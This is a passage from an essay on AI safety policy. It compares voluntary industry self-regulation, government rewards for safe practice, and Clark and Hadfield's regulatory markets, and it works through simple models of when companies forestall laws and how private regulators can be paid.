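Companies may also improve safety so that the public will stop asking for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares a public campaign for regulation to a new competitor entering a market. People have to organise and persuade legislators, which takes time and money. If companies do enough voluntarily, the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

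In a simplified version, let L be the public's benefit from a law, V its benefit from what companies do voluntarily, and K the cost of campaigning. Assume that a campaign always succeeds. People will then start one only if L − V is greater than K, so companies can prevent the law by making V at least L − K.

Suppose a stricter law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. To avoid the law, companies must voluntarily provide safety measures worth 70 to the public, which leaves the public as well off as if it had paid for the campaign and won. If campaigning would cost 80, companies need to provide only 20. They can provide less when the people at risk find it harder to organise, and nothing if the campaign would cost more than the law is worth.

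This assumes that companies can act together without free riding and that people can see how much those companies are doing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had trouble with both.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied actual releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. This supports the argument, though places where more people join such groups may also have more lawsuits or more pressure from neighbours.

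Voluntary action can have a less attractive motive. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, companies sometimes lobby for bad rules and then profit from being "good citizens" who exceed them. Society may gain or lose, depending on how costly it is for companies to influence the government. In the simplified version, companies could then reduce L as well as raise V.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which companies' fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The experiments can't show how often this has stopped an actual law. The carmakers' braking pledge may be one example, since it covered almost the whole industry and NHTSA waited seven years before proposing a rule.

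### When rewards can foreclose a mandate

Arbel claims that his measures "foreclose nothing" because they are compatible with every other kind of regulation. This is correct when a law has no chance of passing, since companies then have nothing to forestall. It was reasonable to see Congress that way in April 2026, but Arbel's claim became less convincing as a federal law began to look possible.

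The effect also depends on what the government rewards. If it pays for better safety tests and publishes them, a later law will be easier to write, which lowers K, and probably more useful, which raises L. Both changes make the law more likely. Arbel has this in mind when he says that rewards would build the foundations for future regulation.

A reward for visible good behaviour mainly raises V. Suppose companies could forestall a law by spending $50 million on voluntary measures. A 25% tax credit would reduce the companies' cost to $37.5 million, so taxpayers would be helping them avoid the law. This might still be worthwhile if the voluntary measures were nearly as strong as the law would have been.

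Arbel's argument about reasonable care depends on most companies adopting good practices, but the experiments suggest that the public is most likely to decide it doesn't need a law when most companies have done so.

Companies that expect a law may use voluntary rules to influence what it requires. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) points out that governments have often built on systems that industries created, which gives an industry a reason to write its own rules early. Rewarding companies for following such rules then wouldn't prevent a mandate, but it might help them get a weak one.

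### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield propose a way to use competition without leaving safety voluntary. The government would set the results companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for its business. Unlike in self-regulation, the industry would not choose its own goals.

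The government could set a numerical target, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent payments. A private regulator might then build software that constantly samples the bank's transactions, and a competing regulator might find a cheaper or more accurate method. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments can't easily develop such tools themselves, and that leaving standards to industry takes decisions about values away from elected officials. They also expect private regulators to work in several countries, with a licence from each. Clark works for Anthropic, which would presumably be one of the companies buying these services.

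The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose securities they rated paid them. Clark and Hadfield discuss that failure and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about relying on private oversight. They find more hopeful examples in the certification of medical devices and in Britain's regulation of lawyers.

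The government might try to keep private regulators honest by paying them for results. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulator that can either spend money on good detection tools or do a cheap, useless job. AI companies see which it has chosen before deciding whether to be careful. In the model, paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught doesn't work. A good regulator frightens the companies into behaving well, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties. It then stops paying for good tools, and the companies go back to taking risks.

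Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator but taking the money back if it misses unsafe behaviour. Suppose good tools cost $1 million and the government offers $1.2 million. A good regulator deters the companies, keeps the payment and makes $200,000. A poor one spends nothing on tools but misses the companies' unsafe behaviour and loses the payment.

The payment g must be greater than (r₁ − r₂)/(1 − q²), where r₁ and r₂ are the profits of a poor and a good regulator before the payment, and q is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the regulator oversees two competing companies and must catch both to keep the payment. If q is zero, g only has to cover the extra $1 million that a poor regulator earns. If q is 50%, g must be more than $1.33 million, because a poor regulator will sometimes keep the payment by luck.

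Larger payments attract more good regulators but also increase over-regulation when the risks are low. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against overly generous payments, except where an accident could seriously harm outsiders. That exception probably covers the most dangerous AI systems.

The scheme still needs a capable government to discover what a private regulator missed. If officials learn of it only after an accident, taking back $1.2 million will do little to make up for the harm. They would need to check some of the companies themselves, much as a good certifier tests products it has already approved.

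A regulatory market also requires a law, so it doesn't avoid the political obstacle that led Arbel to propose rewards. Clark and Hadfield suggest that the industry could start one voluntarily before the government takes over supervising it. Arbel's rewards could help there if companies received them only for hiring an independent regulator and meeting the government's goals.
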